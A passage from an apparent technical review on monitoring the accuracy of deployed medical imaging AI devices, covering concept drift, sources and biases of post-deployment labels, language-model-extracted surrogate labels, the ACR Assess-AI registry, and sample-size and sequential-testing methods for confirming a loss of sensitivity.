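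### Why no such method can detect pure concept drift

Suppose a retinopathy tool has screened 1,000 patients when a new guideline makes mild disease referable:

| True grade | Patients | Flagged by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| No disease | 720 | 20 |
| Mild | 80 | 10 |
| Moderate or worse | 200 | 190 |

Under the old guideline, 200 patients have referable disease and the tool catches 190 of them, a sensitivity of 95%. Under the new one, 280 patients have it and the tool catches 200, a sensitivity of 71%. Overall accuracy falls from 96% to 90%. The photographs are the same, so a locked tool gives them the same scores. The new guideline therefore doesn't change the average confidence, MOVAL's estimate, D3M's maximum disagreement or the agreement with any five other networks trained before it took effect.

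The argument applies to every possible monitor that uses only unlabelled target data. Such a monitor can combine the clinic's photographs, any scores calculated from them and everything stored from P, including the source labels. Pure concept drift means that Q(X) = P(X), so the photographs come from the same distribution whether or not the drift has happened. Therefore

probability of an alarm with drift = probability of an alarm without drift

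and the detection rate equals the false alarm rate. An estimate of accuracy fails for the same reason. In the example, the method has to give the same answer whether the true accuracy is 96% or 90%, so it must be wrong by at least three points in one of the two situations.

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) makes a weaker assumption about the shift, allowing the labels and a few of the inputs to change together. If the other inputs are only weakly correlated, the distribution of the inputs alone determines how inputs and labels are related in the new data. On real datasets, the method reduced estimation error by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. But if the inputs haven't changed at all, the method still estimates that the labels haven't either.

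A manufacturer can learn of a new guideline by reading it. If it has stored the original five-step grades, it can apply the new definition to the validation set and recalculate the tool's sensitivity without new labels. Other concept drift is not announced. For example, a better treatment might lower the death rate among patients whose records look the same as before, and a tool that predicts deaths would then overestimate their risk.

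Label-free methods can therefore cover some shifts, each on a condition:

| Change between P and Q | Methods that can help | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift from a new camera, scanner or site | Confidence-based estimation, D3M, EMM | Confidence or disagreement is still related to errors as it was in P |
| Subgroup shift | Importance weighting | The validation set contains enough cases from each subgroup, and the same input has the same chance of each correct answer |
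| Label shift | Confidence-based estimation with corrected disease frequencies | Cases with the same correct answer look the same as before |
| Pure concept drift | None | |

A manufacturer can check from the images whether the validation set contains photographs like the clinic's, but not whether those photographs still have the same correct labels. If concept drift accompanies a new camera, a monitor may detect the camera but still misestimate accuracy. For severe shifts, Li and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample from the clinic to check the calibration and correct it if necessary.

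## Whether true labels become available after deployment

Koch and colleagues recommend their tests for postmarket surveillance because it is a setting "where no labels can be expected". In *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022) make the milder claim that tracking a model's accuracy over time is hard in practice because somebody has to annotate new data periodically.

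The retinal photographs in the 2024 study are a counterexample to the stronger claim, since 99% of them came with an expert's grade. A screening programme that employs graders produces a task label for nearly every photograph, but those grades stop when the programme replaces its graders with a device. Whether labels exist after deployment therefore depends on whether the device works alongside a specialist or replaces one, and on what happens to the patient next.

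### Labels that routine care produces

| Type of device | Label | When it arrives | Which patients get one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image triage | The radiologist's report | When the radiologist reads the scan | Nearly all |
| Cancer screening | A biopsy result, or a cancer diagnosed later | Days or weeks for a biopsy, months or years for a later cancer | Patients recalled for a biopsy, and those whose cancer appears later |
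| Retinal screening | The specialist's grade after a referral | At the appointment | Referred patients who attend |
| Risk prediction | The predicted event or its absence | By the end of the prediction period | All patients whose records cover the period |

A triage device moves scans with a suspected urgent finding up the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the radiologist's reports can supply labels after deployment. Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, used such reports to assess an Aidoc device that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Their 17-facility health system in Atlanta had run the device on 40,490 dedicated pulmonary embolism scans in two years. The researchers excluded scans whose reports gave no usable label.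 In 1,685 reports the radiologist was unsure whether there was a clot, and in 8,127 the radiologist described the scan as too poor for a confident answer. That left 30,678 scans, about three quarters of the total. The excluded scans were probably harder for the device too, so the results may overstate its accuracy in everyday use.

In cancer screening, a biopsy gives a diagnosis from tissue, which is better evidence than a second look at the image, but the result sometimes needs interpretation. *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy* examined 766 pairs of imaging and biopsy reports. In 13 pairs the biopsy result did not fit the images, and another 46 involved lesions that pathologists class as neither clearly benign nor malignant. A patient whom the device clears has no biopsy. If she develops cancer two years later, someone has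 to re-examine the old image to decide whether the cancer was already visible.

In retinal screening, a specialist examines the patients the device refers. Patients it clears may not be photographed again until the next year's screening, and the same device may grade those photographs too. Experts grade ARDA's photographs from India every quarter, which supplies the missing labels, but this is a special labelling exercise and not part of routine care.

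When a device predicts an event, the hospital's records show whether the event happened, so no expert has to supply the label. The records can still be incomplete if a patient dies at home or goes to another hospital.

### Labels that arrive late

If a device predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days and a distribution shift begins on 1 March, the manufacturer cannot measure accuracy after the shift until 31 March at the earliest. Using only the labels that arrive sooner would be misleading, because a death is recorded on the day it happens but survival can be confirmed only after the full 30 days. Ten days after the device has scored 1,000 patients, 20 may have died, and those 20 are the only patients with labels, so mortality among labelled patients is 100%. To avoid this bias, the manufacturer has to wait until 30 days have passed for every patient in the group.

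Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier event in the meantime, such as survival for five days. If the device became worse at predicting five-day survival, that would be an early warning that something had changed. They argue that this substitute need not meet the strict standards for substitute outcomes in treatment trials, because a false alarm in monitoring does much less harm. The manufacturer gets results 25 days sooner but could miss a shift that affects only later deaths.

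### Labels for flagged patients only

Suppose a device screens 1,000 people, of whom 50 are ill:

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose a device screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom are ill, and flags 40 of the ill people and 95 of the others. Its sensitivity is 40/50, or 80%, and its specificity is 855/950, or 90%. If only the 135 flagged people see a specialist, the manufacturer learns that about 30% of the positive results are correct, but learns nothing about the 10 ill people the device missed. If it calculated sensitivity from the known cases alone, it would get 40/40, or 100%. Because of this error, known as verification bias, the result would be 100% however many ill people the device had missed.

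The share of correct positive results is a poor substitute for sensitivity because it also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a new camera makes the device flag only 30 of the 50 ill people, along with the same 95 healthy ones. The share of correct positives falls from 30% to 24%. It would fall to about the same level if the device worked as well as before but only 38 people in 1,000 were ill, because the device would then flag about 30 of them and 96 healthy people. In both situations the specialist sees about 126 people and finds 30 of them ill, but the device has missed 20 ill people in the first and 8 in the second.

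To tell the two apart, the manufacturer has to arrange for specialists to examine some of the people whom the device cleared. If they check a random fraction r of the negatives and find d ill people, the estimate is

estimated sensitivity = TP/(TP + d/r)

where TP is the number of ill people the device flagged. In the original example, a random tenth of the 865 negatives is 86 or 87 people, and it contains one of the 10 missed patients on average. With d = 1 and r = 0.1, the estimate is 40/(40 + 10), the correct 80%. The actual number found varies by chance:

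| Missed patients found | Probability | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 67% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 57% or lower |

The check removes the bias, but it takes far more than 87 examinations to confirm a loss of accuracy.

Selective follow-up also affects devices that work in hospitals. *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) examines CT scans of the heart's arteries at one institution in San Diego. The reference test for a narrowed artery is invasive angiography, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the arteries and injects dye. Of 7,847 patients who had the CT scan, some of whom the researchers excluded because of earlier procedures, 847 had angiography within 90 days. Doctors use the CT scan to decide who needs angiography,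 so these patients are not a random sample.

Mansuri and colleagues faced the same problem with a second Aidoc device, which looks for clots on routine CT scans taken for other reasons. Of the 37,191 patients' scans they studied, 1,225 were followed within 30 days by a scan designed to find clots. The original reports mentioned a definite or possible clot in 7.4% of these 1,225 scans, compared with 1.4% of all the routine scans. The device had flagged 42 of the 61 clots that the follow-up scans confirmed. The researchers warn that this figure does not measure the device's accuracy in general, because the group was selected by clinical suspicion.

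Even a large dataset can't show how many cases a device missed if reviewers check only positive results. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), Rohren and colleagues used a language model to process reports from 332,809 head CT scans at 37 American practices. To measure accuracy, radiologists reviewed the images and reports of 200 randomly chosen positive scans. Such a review can show how many alarms were false, but not how many haemorrhages the device missed.

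### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

Feng and colleagues use the example of a device that warns staff when a patient's blood pressure is about to fall dangerously low. Staff respond with fluids or drugs. If the blood pressure stays up, nobody knows whether the warning was wrong or the treatment worked.

Suppose 100 patients would have such an episode without treatment, and the device warns about 80 of them and about 20 patients who would not have one. Staff treat everyone with a warning and prevent 50 of the 80 episodes. The records then show 30 episodes after 100 warnings, and 20 episodes without a warning. Only 30% of the warnings look correct, when the true figure is 80%. The device's sensitivity appears to be 60% (30/50), when it is also 80%.

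If the staff later become quicker and prevent 70 of the 80 episodes, the apparent sensitivity falls to 10/30, or 33%. A control chart of accuracy would then raise an alarm, even though neither the patients nor the device has changed. Feng and colleagues write that the performance of a more effective device will appear to decline faster.

Feng and colleagues consider the best statistical solution to be withholding the device's predictions from a randomly chosen group of patients, whose outcomes then show what happens without warnings. Whether this is ethical depends on how much those patients would lose by going without the predictions. The alternative is to adjust for treatment with causal inference, a family of statistical methods for estimating what would have happened otherwise. These methods rely on strong assumptions, which must hold at every point in time when monitoring is continuous.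 They conclude that no definitive solution exists.

Devices that detect a disease already visible on a scan mostly avoid this problem, because later treatment doesn't change what the scan showed.

### Reports written after the radiologist has seen the device's answer

In the Atlanta health system, radiologists could see the device's answer before writing their reports. Mansuri and colleagues therefore say they measured performance against AI-exposed reports rather than an independent standard. They expect this exposure to make the device look better, because a flag can lead a radiologist to confirm a faint clot they would otherwise have missed.

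They find it implausible that a radiologist who has seen a clot would leave it out because the device had found none. However, a negative answer could also make a radiologist search less carefully in the first place. Suppose 100 scans contain clots and the device flags 80 of them. The table shows how its apparent sensitivity depends on the radiologist:

| How the radiologist works | Clots reported, flagged scans | Clots reported, other scans | Apparent sensitivity |
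|---|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the device's answer | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 80% |
| Confirms every correct flag | 80 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 82% |
| Also searches unflagged scans less carefully | 80 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 87% |

A radiologist who copied the device's answers would make its sensitivity look like 100%. Radiologists may come to trust a device more over the years. Their reports would then agree with it more often, which could hide a real loss of accuracy from monitoring.

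Mansuri and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 86.8%, lower than the 94.9% the manufacturer had reported from 499 cases when the FDA cleared the device. Exposure probably raised the 86.8% figure, so it cannot explain why that figure is lower. The researchers could not confirm that the hospitals used the same software version the manufacturer had tested, and they regard the comparison as illustrative.

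To keep the device from influencing the labels, experts can label some cases without seeing its answer. Feng and colleagues describe a project to update a tool that predicts delirium in intensive care. The people assessing patients had to be blinded to the tool and its predictions. Mansuri and colleagues considered a blinded second reading of the scans on which the device and the report disagreed, but found it unfeasible at their scale. They add that a single second reader would not settle the subtle cases, on which radiologists often disagree.

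### Extracting surrogate labels from reports

A radiology report is free text, so a person or a language model has to turn it into a label before a computer can compare it with the device's answer. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that radiologists fairly often make this comparison by hand, and that ten of the participants were not monitoring their AI at all. A language model can label tens of thousands of reports, but these are surrogate labels because they record what the radiologist wrote, which may not be what the patient had.

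Published tests suggest that extraction works well for clearly worded findings. In *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025), six institutions each collected 500 reports, 100 in each of five categories, and ran the same model on them with the same instructions. Klenske, writing for the Radiological Society of North America, gives an accuracy of about 95% at one site and explains that pneumonia was harder because reports on it are often ambiguous. Mansuri and colleagues refined their instructions on 300 reports and tested them on another 200, and the model's labels matched the experts' 97% of the time in that test.

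Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues tested their model on a harder task, placing each artery in one of six categories of narrowing. The model's category matched the expert readers' for 967 of 1,077 arteries (90%) and was off by one category for 103 of the other 110.

A label can be extracted correctly from a report and still be wrong because the report is wrong. For 138 arteries, the San Diego team had both the experts' reading and a later angiogram. The CT label and the angiogram disagreed on whether 42 of these arteries were seriously narrowed, and in 38 of those cases the model had extracted the report correctly. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the CT examination or its interpretation. The model's own uncertainty helped the team find extraction errors, but it did not significantly help them find reports that disagreed with the angiogram.

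Reports also omit findings. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) compared report-derived labels for an enlarged heart with experts' readings of the same 2,160 chest X-rays and found almost no agreement. The report-derived labels missed 1,066 enlarged hearts. For 1,011 of these, the report did not mention the heart's size, and most of those X-rays were labeled "No Finding". A device that correctly flagged these hearts would appear to produce about a thousand false positives. Surrogate labels are therefore more dependable for findings that radiologists always mention, such as a clot on a scan ordered to look for one.

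### What an error in the surrogate does to the estimate

*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a perfect device and judged it against imperfect labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The labels are correct for all 100, but they also mark 90 of the 900 healthy patients (10%) as ill. The device flags only the 100 ill patients, while 190 have a positive label, so its sensitivity appears to be 100/190, or 53%.

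In general, if the errors of the labels and the device are unrelated,

apparent sensitivity = [πas + (1 − π)(1 − b)(1 − c)] / [πa + (1 − π)(1 − b)]

Here π is the share of patients who are ill, a and b are the sensitivity and specificity of the labels, and s and c are those of the device. When a disease is rare, even a small error rate among the many healthy patients produces more false positive labels than true ones. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore advise prioritizing specificity when extracting labels for rare findings. When 90% of patients have a condition, missed cases become the problem, and labels that miss 10% of the ill make a perfect device's specificity look like 53%.

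A small labelling error could account for the whole drop in sensitivity seen in Atlanta. The language model labelled 3,279 of the 30,678 scans as showing a clot, and the device had flagged 86.8% of these, or about 2,846. If the model had wrongly labelled 1% of the negative reports as positive, about 277 of the 3,279 labels would be wrong, and the device would have flagged almost none of those scans. Its true sensitivity would then be about 2,846/3,002, or 95%, the same as at clearance. Some of the drop is probably real, though, because the device detected 99.3% of the largest clots but only 72.9% of those in the smallest branches, where one would expect more misses.

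The validation of the language model cannot rule out an error of that size. When uncertain reports were excluded, the model had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92%. The published figures imply that only about a third of the validation reports were negative, so the 92% is based on roughly 70 reports at most. The model must have done better on the full set, because a specificity of 92% would mean that about 2,400 of the 3,279 positive labels were wrong, and the device would have to have flagged most of those scans too. But 70 reports are too few to show whether the true specificity was 98%, 99% or 99.9%.

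A constant label error distorts every month's figure equally only while the disease stays equally common. With perfect label sensitivity and a label specificity of 99%, a perfect device appears to have a sensitivity of 92% when 10% of patients are ill, and 84% when 5% are. A seasonal fall in disease from 10% to 5% would therefore look like a drop of eight percentage points in the device's sensitivity. If the manufacturer has measured a and b by having people read a sample of reports, it can solve the formula for s and correct the estimate, provided that the sample contains enough negative reports.

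The formula also assumes that the device's errors are unrelated to the radiologist's. If both miss the same faint clots, the surrogate labels can make the device look more accurate than it is.

### Assess-AI

The American College of Radiology runs a national registry that collects surrogate labels (*American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry*, 2024). Participating sites submit each scan's metadata, the device's result, the patient's demographic details and the text of the radiologist's report.

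According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the site first removes identifying details other than the scan date. The registry then sends the radiologist's report to a commercial language model with a question, such as whether the radiologist reports bleeding inside the skull. The model returns "positive" or "negative", and the registry compares this with the device's result. Each site can see how often its device's results match its reports, and how this compares with the national figure and with similar facilities. ACR calls the model's answers "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has annotated the cases.

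ACR (2026) lists twelve uses that the registry supports, including pulmonary embolism, collapsed lung, spinal fracture and misplaced tubes. A radiologist can assess all twelve from the scan. The list includes breast density but not breast cancer detection, for which the label would have to come from a biopsy or a later diagnosis.

ACR acknowledges that language models can invent findings or be overconfident, and says it tests its instructions and monitors the models' performance. But the FAQs give no error rates for the extraction, and without them a site cannot calculate the device's sensitivity from its agreement rate. A fall in agreement could come from the device, a change in how radiologists write or a change of language model. The national comparison should help identify the cause, because a new language model would affect many sites at once, while a new scanner would affect only one.

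*ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, published in Radiology Business, reported that only four health systems were fully live on the registry, with dozens more preparing to join. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, who present the registry to hospital administrators, write that many organisations discover gaps in their performance monitoring only after they have started using AI. An accreditation programme that ACR announced in December 2026 may give facilities more reason to join. It will assess how they monitor their AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

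### Panels of language models as judges

Some newer devices draft the whole radiology report, so a monitor cannot simply compare one yes-or-no answer with another. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, September 2026) describes an FDA research contract to develop a way of judging such reports. The contract took effect on 22 June 2026 and runs for 18 months. Cognita belongs to the same group of companies as Radiology Partners, which provides radiology services across the United States.

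Cognita plans to have several language models grade both human-written and generated reports and combine their grades. Radiologists will review the reports with large or clinically important disagreement. The company will apply the method to about one million examinations, whereas a conventional study with human readers covers a few hundred and can miss rare diseases or differences between scanners.

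Evidence on single language models as judges is mixed. *MRI2Rep* (2026) describes a system that generates reports on liver scans. A language model accepted 61.8% of the reports, while two radiologists who saw only the images accepted 75% and 70% of a sample of 40. These overall rates don't show whether the model and the radiologists rejected the same reports, though the developers regard the model's greater strictness as desirable caution. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Prognostic Prediction in Cervical Cancer* compared grades case by case. Agreement was 0.74 between two radiologists and 0.28 between the language model and their consensus, where 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison covered only 18 cases, so both figures are imprecise.

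A panel improves on a single judge only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always err on the same reports. Language models trained on similar text may well share errors, as the five networks in the Stanford haemorrhage monitor did.

A panel also doesn't remove the need for human labels. Cognita's method builds on GREEN, an earlier tool that looks for clinically important differences between a generated report and a radiologist's. If the radiologist has only edited the device's draft, any error the radiologist missed is in both reports, so the panel would not detect it.

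### Devices for which the statement holds

Koch and colleagues assume that no true labels will arrive after deployment. This assumption fits best in the case they apply it to, a retinal tool that grades photographs in place of a specialist. Even there, it is too strong for patients the tool refers, because their appointments show how many of the referrals were correct. Patients the tool clears get no true labels unless somebody pays for extra grading, and without those labels the tool's sensitivity can't be measured.

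In cancer screening, biopsy results on recalled patients arrive within weeks, but true labels for missed cancers are unavailable for the first months or years. For risk prediction, labels become available once the prediction period has passed, but they can mislead if staff act on the device's warnings, because treatment may prevent the predicted event. A manufacturer can use the recorded outcomes with more confidence when treatment seldom prevents the event.

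Labels are available for image triage devices after deployment because radiologists report nearly every scan. A manufacturer that can obtain these reports can track, almost from the first day, how often the device agrees with radiologists. To measure accuracy, it also needs a smaller set of cases labelled by experts who have not seen the device's answer. If the hospital later lets the device clear normal scans without a radiologist, those scans will no longer have an independent report, and the manufacturer will lack labels for them, as the maker of the retinal tool does.

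## How many labels it takes to confirm a loss of accuracy

When routine care doesn't produce usable labels, the manufacturer or a hospital can pay experts to label a sample of the device's cases. Only diseased patients count towards sensitivity, so if the disease is rare, the experts have to examine many healthy patients to find enough diseased ones.

### Estimating sensitivity

To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, the manufacturer needs

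n = z² × s(1 − s)/d²

diseased cases, where z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 0.85 and a margin of 0.05, n is 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15/0.05², or 196. If 5% of patients have the disease, experts must label about 3,920 randomly chosen cases to find that many.

The same sample would contain more than 3,700 healthy patients, enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within one percentage point. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* bases its sample size on sensitivity for this reason.

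The team that monitors ARDA in Tamil Nadu labels about 400 photographs a quarter. If 7.8% of them showed referable disease, as in Google's American validation set, each quarter's sample would contain about 31 diseased eyes. An estimated sensitivity of 85% would then have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so the team would have to pool several quarters to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity.

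A manufacturer can reduce the number of labels it needs by choosing a sample in which disease is more common. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a hospital tool whose developers expected a sensitivity of 80%. They calculated that they needed 1,265 eyes if 7% were referable, but they used clinical records to assemble a sample in which 18% were referable, so they needed only 492. Both samples contain about 89 referable eyes. The developers wanted a confidence interval 10 points wide, which by the formula above requires about 246 referable eyes. With 89, the interval is about 17 points wide.

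Enriching the sample with diseased eyes gives an unbiased estimate of sensitivity only if those eyes resemble the diseased eyes the clinic normally sees. If they come from records that contain mostly severe disease, which is easier to recognise, the estimate will be too high.

### Testing for a fall

Suppose the manufacturer wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from s₀ = 0.85 to s₁ = 0.75. It accepts a false alarm rate of 5% and wants to detect such a fall 80% of the time. The number of diseased cases is then

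n = [z_α√(s₀(1 − s₀)) + z_β√(s₁(1 − s₁))]²/(s₀ − s₁)²

with z_α = 1.645 for the one-sided 5% level and z_β = 0.842 for the 80% detection rate. This gives 91 diseased cases, or about 1,820 random cases at 5% prevalence. The manufacturer would raise an alarm if the device had caught 71 or fewer of the 91. At ARDA's rate, labelling 1,820 photographs would take more than a year.

The formula assumes that the original 0.85 is known exactly. If it also comes from a small sample, the manufacturer needs more cases. If the samples from before and after the sale were the same size, each would need about 197 diseased cases.

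Halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to confirm it. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) planned a before-and-after comparison that needed 2,046 examinations per group to compare recall rates of 14.3% and 17.5%. Comparing rates of 13.0% and 14.6%, which are half as far apart, needed 7,291 per group.

A hospital may want to check for a loss of accuracy in each of five subgroups, not just on average. Each subgroup needs its own 91 diseased cases, or 455 in total, which takes 9,100 cases overall if the disease is equally common in all five. With the Bonferroni correction for five tests, each test runs at the 1% level and needs 143 diseased cases. The overall total then rises to 14,300 cases, almost eight times as many as the single test needs.

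Even this figure is enough only if the manufacturer knows each patient's subgroup and can draw equal numbers from each. If it samples at random and the smallest subgroup makes up 5% of patients, it has to label about 57,000 cases to find 143 diseased patients in that subgroup.

### Choosing τ

The calculations so far count any real fall as a loss, which means that the tolerated drop, τ, is zero. The table shows how τ affects the number of labels when sensitivity has in fact fallen from 0.85 to 0.75:

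| τ (points) | Lowest tolerated sensitivity | Diseased cases | Random cases at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 91 | 1,820 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 151 | 3,020 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 419 | 8,380 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 1,216 | 24,320 |

A more tolerant manufacturer needs more labels to confirm the same fall, because the test has to distinguish 0.75 from the lowest tolerated value rather than from 0.85. If τ is 10 points, no number of labels would justify an alarm, since the whole fall is within the tolerance. The manufacturer therefore has to choose both the fall it will tolerate and the larger fall it must not miss. The gap between the two largely determines how many labels it needs.

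A manufacturer can set what Dolin and colleagues call a clinically meaningful drop by counting the additional patients the device would miss. If a programme screens 100,000 people a year and 5% are ill, each percentage point of sensitivity lost means 50 more missed patients a year, so a τ of 5 points allows for 250. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the missed patients. A patient with moderate retinopathy may be caught at next year's screening, but one with proliferative disease may lose sight before then, so a manufacturer could reasonably set a smaller τ for severe disease.

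*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the sensitivity of a lung nodule detector fell by about 4 points when a lower radiation dose was simulated on CT scans. Thicker slices of 5 mm lowered it by 19 points. The study had only 21 cases, too few for firm conclusions. If τ were 5 points, the fall from the lower dose would be acceptable, but the fall from thicker slices would not. For a device that starts at 85% sensitivity, confirming that sensitivity had fallen at all would take about 27 diseased cases if the true fall were 19 points and 527 if it were 4.

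The manufacturer has to fix τ before it sees the labels. Otherwise it can pick a value that the result just satisfies, and the stated error rates no longer apply.

### Labelling the informative cases

Most of the labels in a random sample go to patients who are plainly healthy. The device's scores can direct experts to more informative cases, as in this invented clinic with a prevalence of 5% and a sensitivity of 85%:

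| Device's score | Share of patients | Share of these who are ill | Cases labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10% | 42.5% | 240 |
| Just below the cut-off | 10% | 6.5% | 680 |
| Low | 80% | 0.125% | 780 |

These 1,700 labels estimate sensitivity about as precisely as 3,920 random ones. The manufacturer multiplies the share of ill patients found in each band by the band's share of all patients. On average, the results show that 5% of all patients are ill and 4.25% are both ill and flagged, which gives the correct sensitivity of 85%. Without this reweighting, the manufacturer would count about 102 flagged patients among 147 ill ones and get a sensitivity of 69%.

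The estimate is valid only if every case has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for labeling. A manufacturer that labels no low-scoring cases can't find diseased eyes that the device scores very low because of a new camera. If a shift makes the scores less informative, the reweighted estimate is still correct on average but becomes less precise.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide cases into groups and, when choosing which to label within each group, favour those the model is more likely to have got wrong. They tested this on a tabular dataset of 285 breast cancer cases, seven of which the classifier had got wrong. With 50 labels, their estimate of the error rate was as precise as one from labelling about 82 randomly chosen cases. Favouring likely errors without the grouping did slightly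 worse than random sampling, so choosing cases by scores that predict errors poorly can waste labels.

A manufacturer can also optimise the labelling probabilities for the quantity it wants to estimate. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn how the chance of labelling a case should depend on a model's uncertainty about it. On chest X-rays, the expert labels they collected this way were as informative as nearly three times as many chosen at random. However, they were comparing how common enlarged hearts are in patients above and below 40, and part of the gain came from using model predictions for the unlabelled X-rays, so a manufacturer measuring sensitivity may see a smaller gain.

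### Correcting many cheap labels with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a model's labels for many cases with expert labels for a few. The cheap labels could be the surrogates that a language model extracts from radiology reports. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where f is the model's label for each of the N unlabelled cases x̃ and the n expert-labelled cases x, and y is the expert's label. Suppose a language model judges that a device was wrong on 12% of 10,000 scans. On another 500 scans, chosen at random, the model finds errors in 12.5% and experts find them in 10%. The corrected error rate is 12% + 10% − 12.5%, or 9.5%.

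The correction removes the model's bias even if the model is poor, as long as the expert-labelled cases are a random sample of the same population and were not used to train the model. But how much it reduces the number of expert labels needed depends on the model's quality. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), when unlabelled cases are plentiful, the reduction is a share of about R², the squared correlation between the predictions and the true labels.

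R² can be low for rare events even when the model seems accurate. Suppose the language model flags 80% of the device's errors and wrongly flags 5% of its correct answers. If the device is wrong on 10% of cases, R² is 0.46 and the manufacturer needs almost 50% fewer expert labels, but R² falls to 0.18 if the device is wrong on only 2% of cases.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in medical data. To detect a difference of 4 mmHg in average blood pressure, a study needed 187 measured patients without model predictions and 142 with them. To detect a one-percentage-point change in the prevalence of melanoma, which appeared in 1.8% of skin images, predictions reduced the number needed only from 1,334 to 1,296, although the best image model had an AUROC of 0.83.

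A manufacturer with several models can send each case to those worth their cost and concentrate expert labels where the chosen models leave the most uncertainty. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) test this method in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, including for monitoring clinical consistency. They report that it can narrow confidence intervals, by amounts that vary with the models' costs and errors.

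### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A manufacturer may not need all 91 diseased cases if the result is clear after 40. But stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 would cause too many false alarms, as uncorrected weekly tests do. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) proposes group sequential testing, which uses a threshold stricter than 0.05 at each check. With five planned checks and no correction, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an overall false alarm rate of about 14%. Pocock's method, which the paper uses, lowers this to 5% by testing at about the 1.6% level each time.

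Wald's sequential probability ratio test updates a score after every diseased case. To compare a sensitivity of 0.85 with one of 0.75, the manufacturer starts the score at 1 and multiplies it by 0.25/0.15 = 1.67 for each case the device missed and by 0.75/0.85 = 0.88 for each case it caught. The manufacturer raises an alarm if the score reaches 16 and stops without one if it falls to 0.21. These limits give error rates close to those of the 91-case test. On average, the manufacturer would need about 56 diseased cases if sensitivity had fallen to 0.75, about 45 if it had not fallen, and about 21 if it had fallen to 0.60, though a single test can take more than 91. The manufacturer must set the limits in advance and draw cases at random throughout.

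Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, offer a way to stop an existing fixed-sample test early. At each step, they calculate the probability that the test would reject the null hypothesis with all its planned data, and stop when this probability is high enough.

Sequential tests also let experts choose cases where they expect errors instead of sampling at random. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) audited a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. After each label, their program predicted where the model was weakest and used that prediction to choose the next case. Some of these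 audits across their experiments reached a conclusion after as few as 20 labels.

The audit is designed to find difficult cases, so it can't estimate average accuracy. It can show that the device performs below a set standard in some sufficiently large subgroup. If it finds no such subgroup, the device has passed only that audit, and Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that a device is robust because it passed a weak audit.

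*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines prediction-powered inference with continuous checking. Its monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a tolerance. The limit on false alarms is guaranteed however often the manufacturer checks the results. The experiments were not medical. The monitor is also slow to detect a late change because it averages over the whole period since deployment. If a device has a 10% error rate for a year and 20% afterwards, the average doesn't exceed 15% until the device has spent a full year at the higher rate.

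### Using a cheap alarm to decide when to buy labels

In two-stage monitoring, the manufacturer collects labels when a test that needs no labels raises an alarm about the device's inputs or outputs. For example, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a change of mammography machine doubled the recall rate. A hospital could see this increase without labels, but would need them to learn whether the additional recalls were finding cancers.

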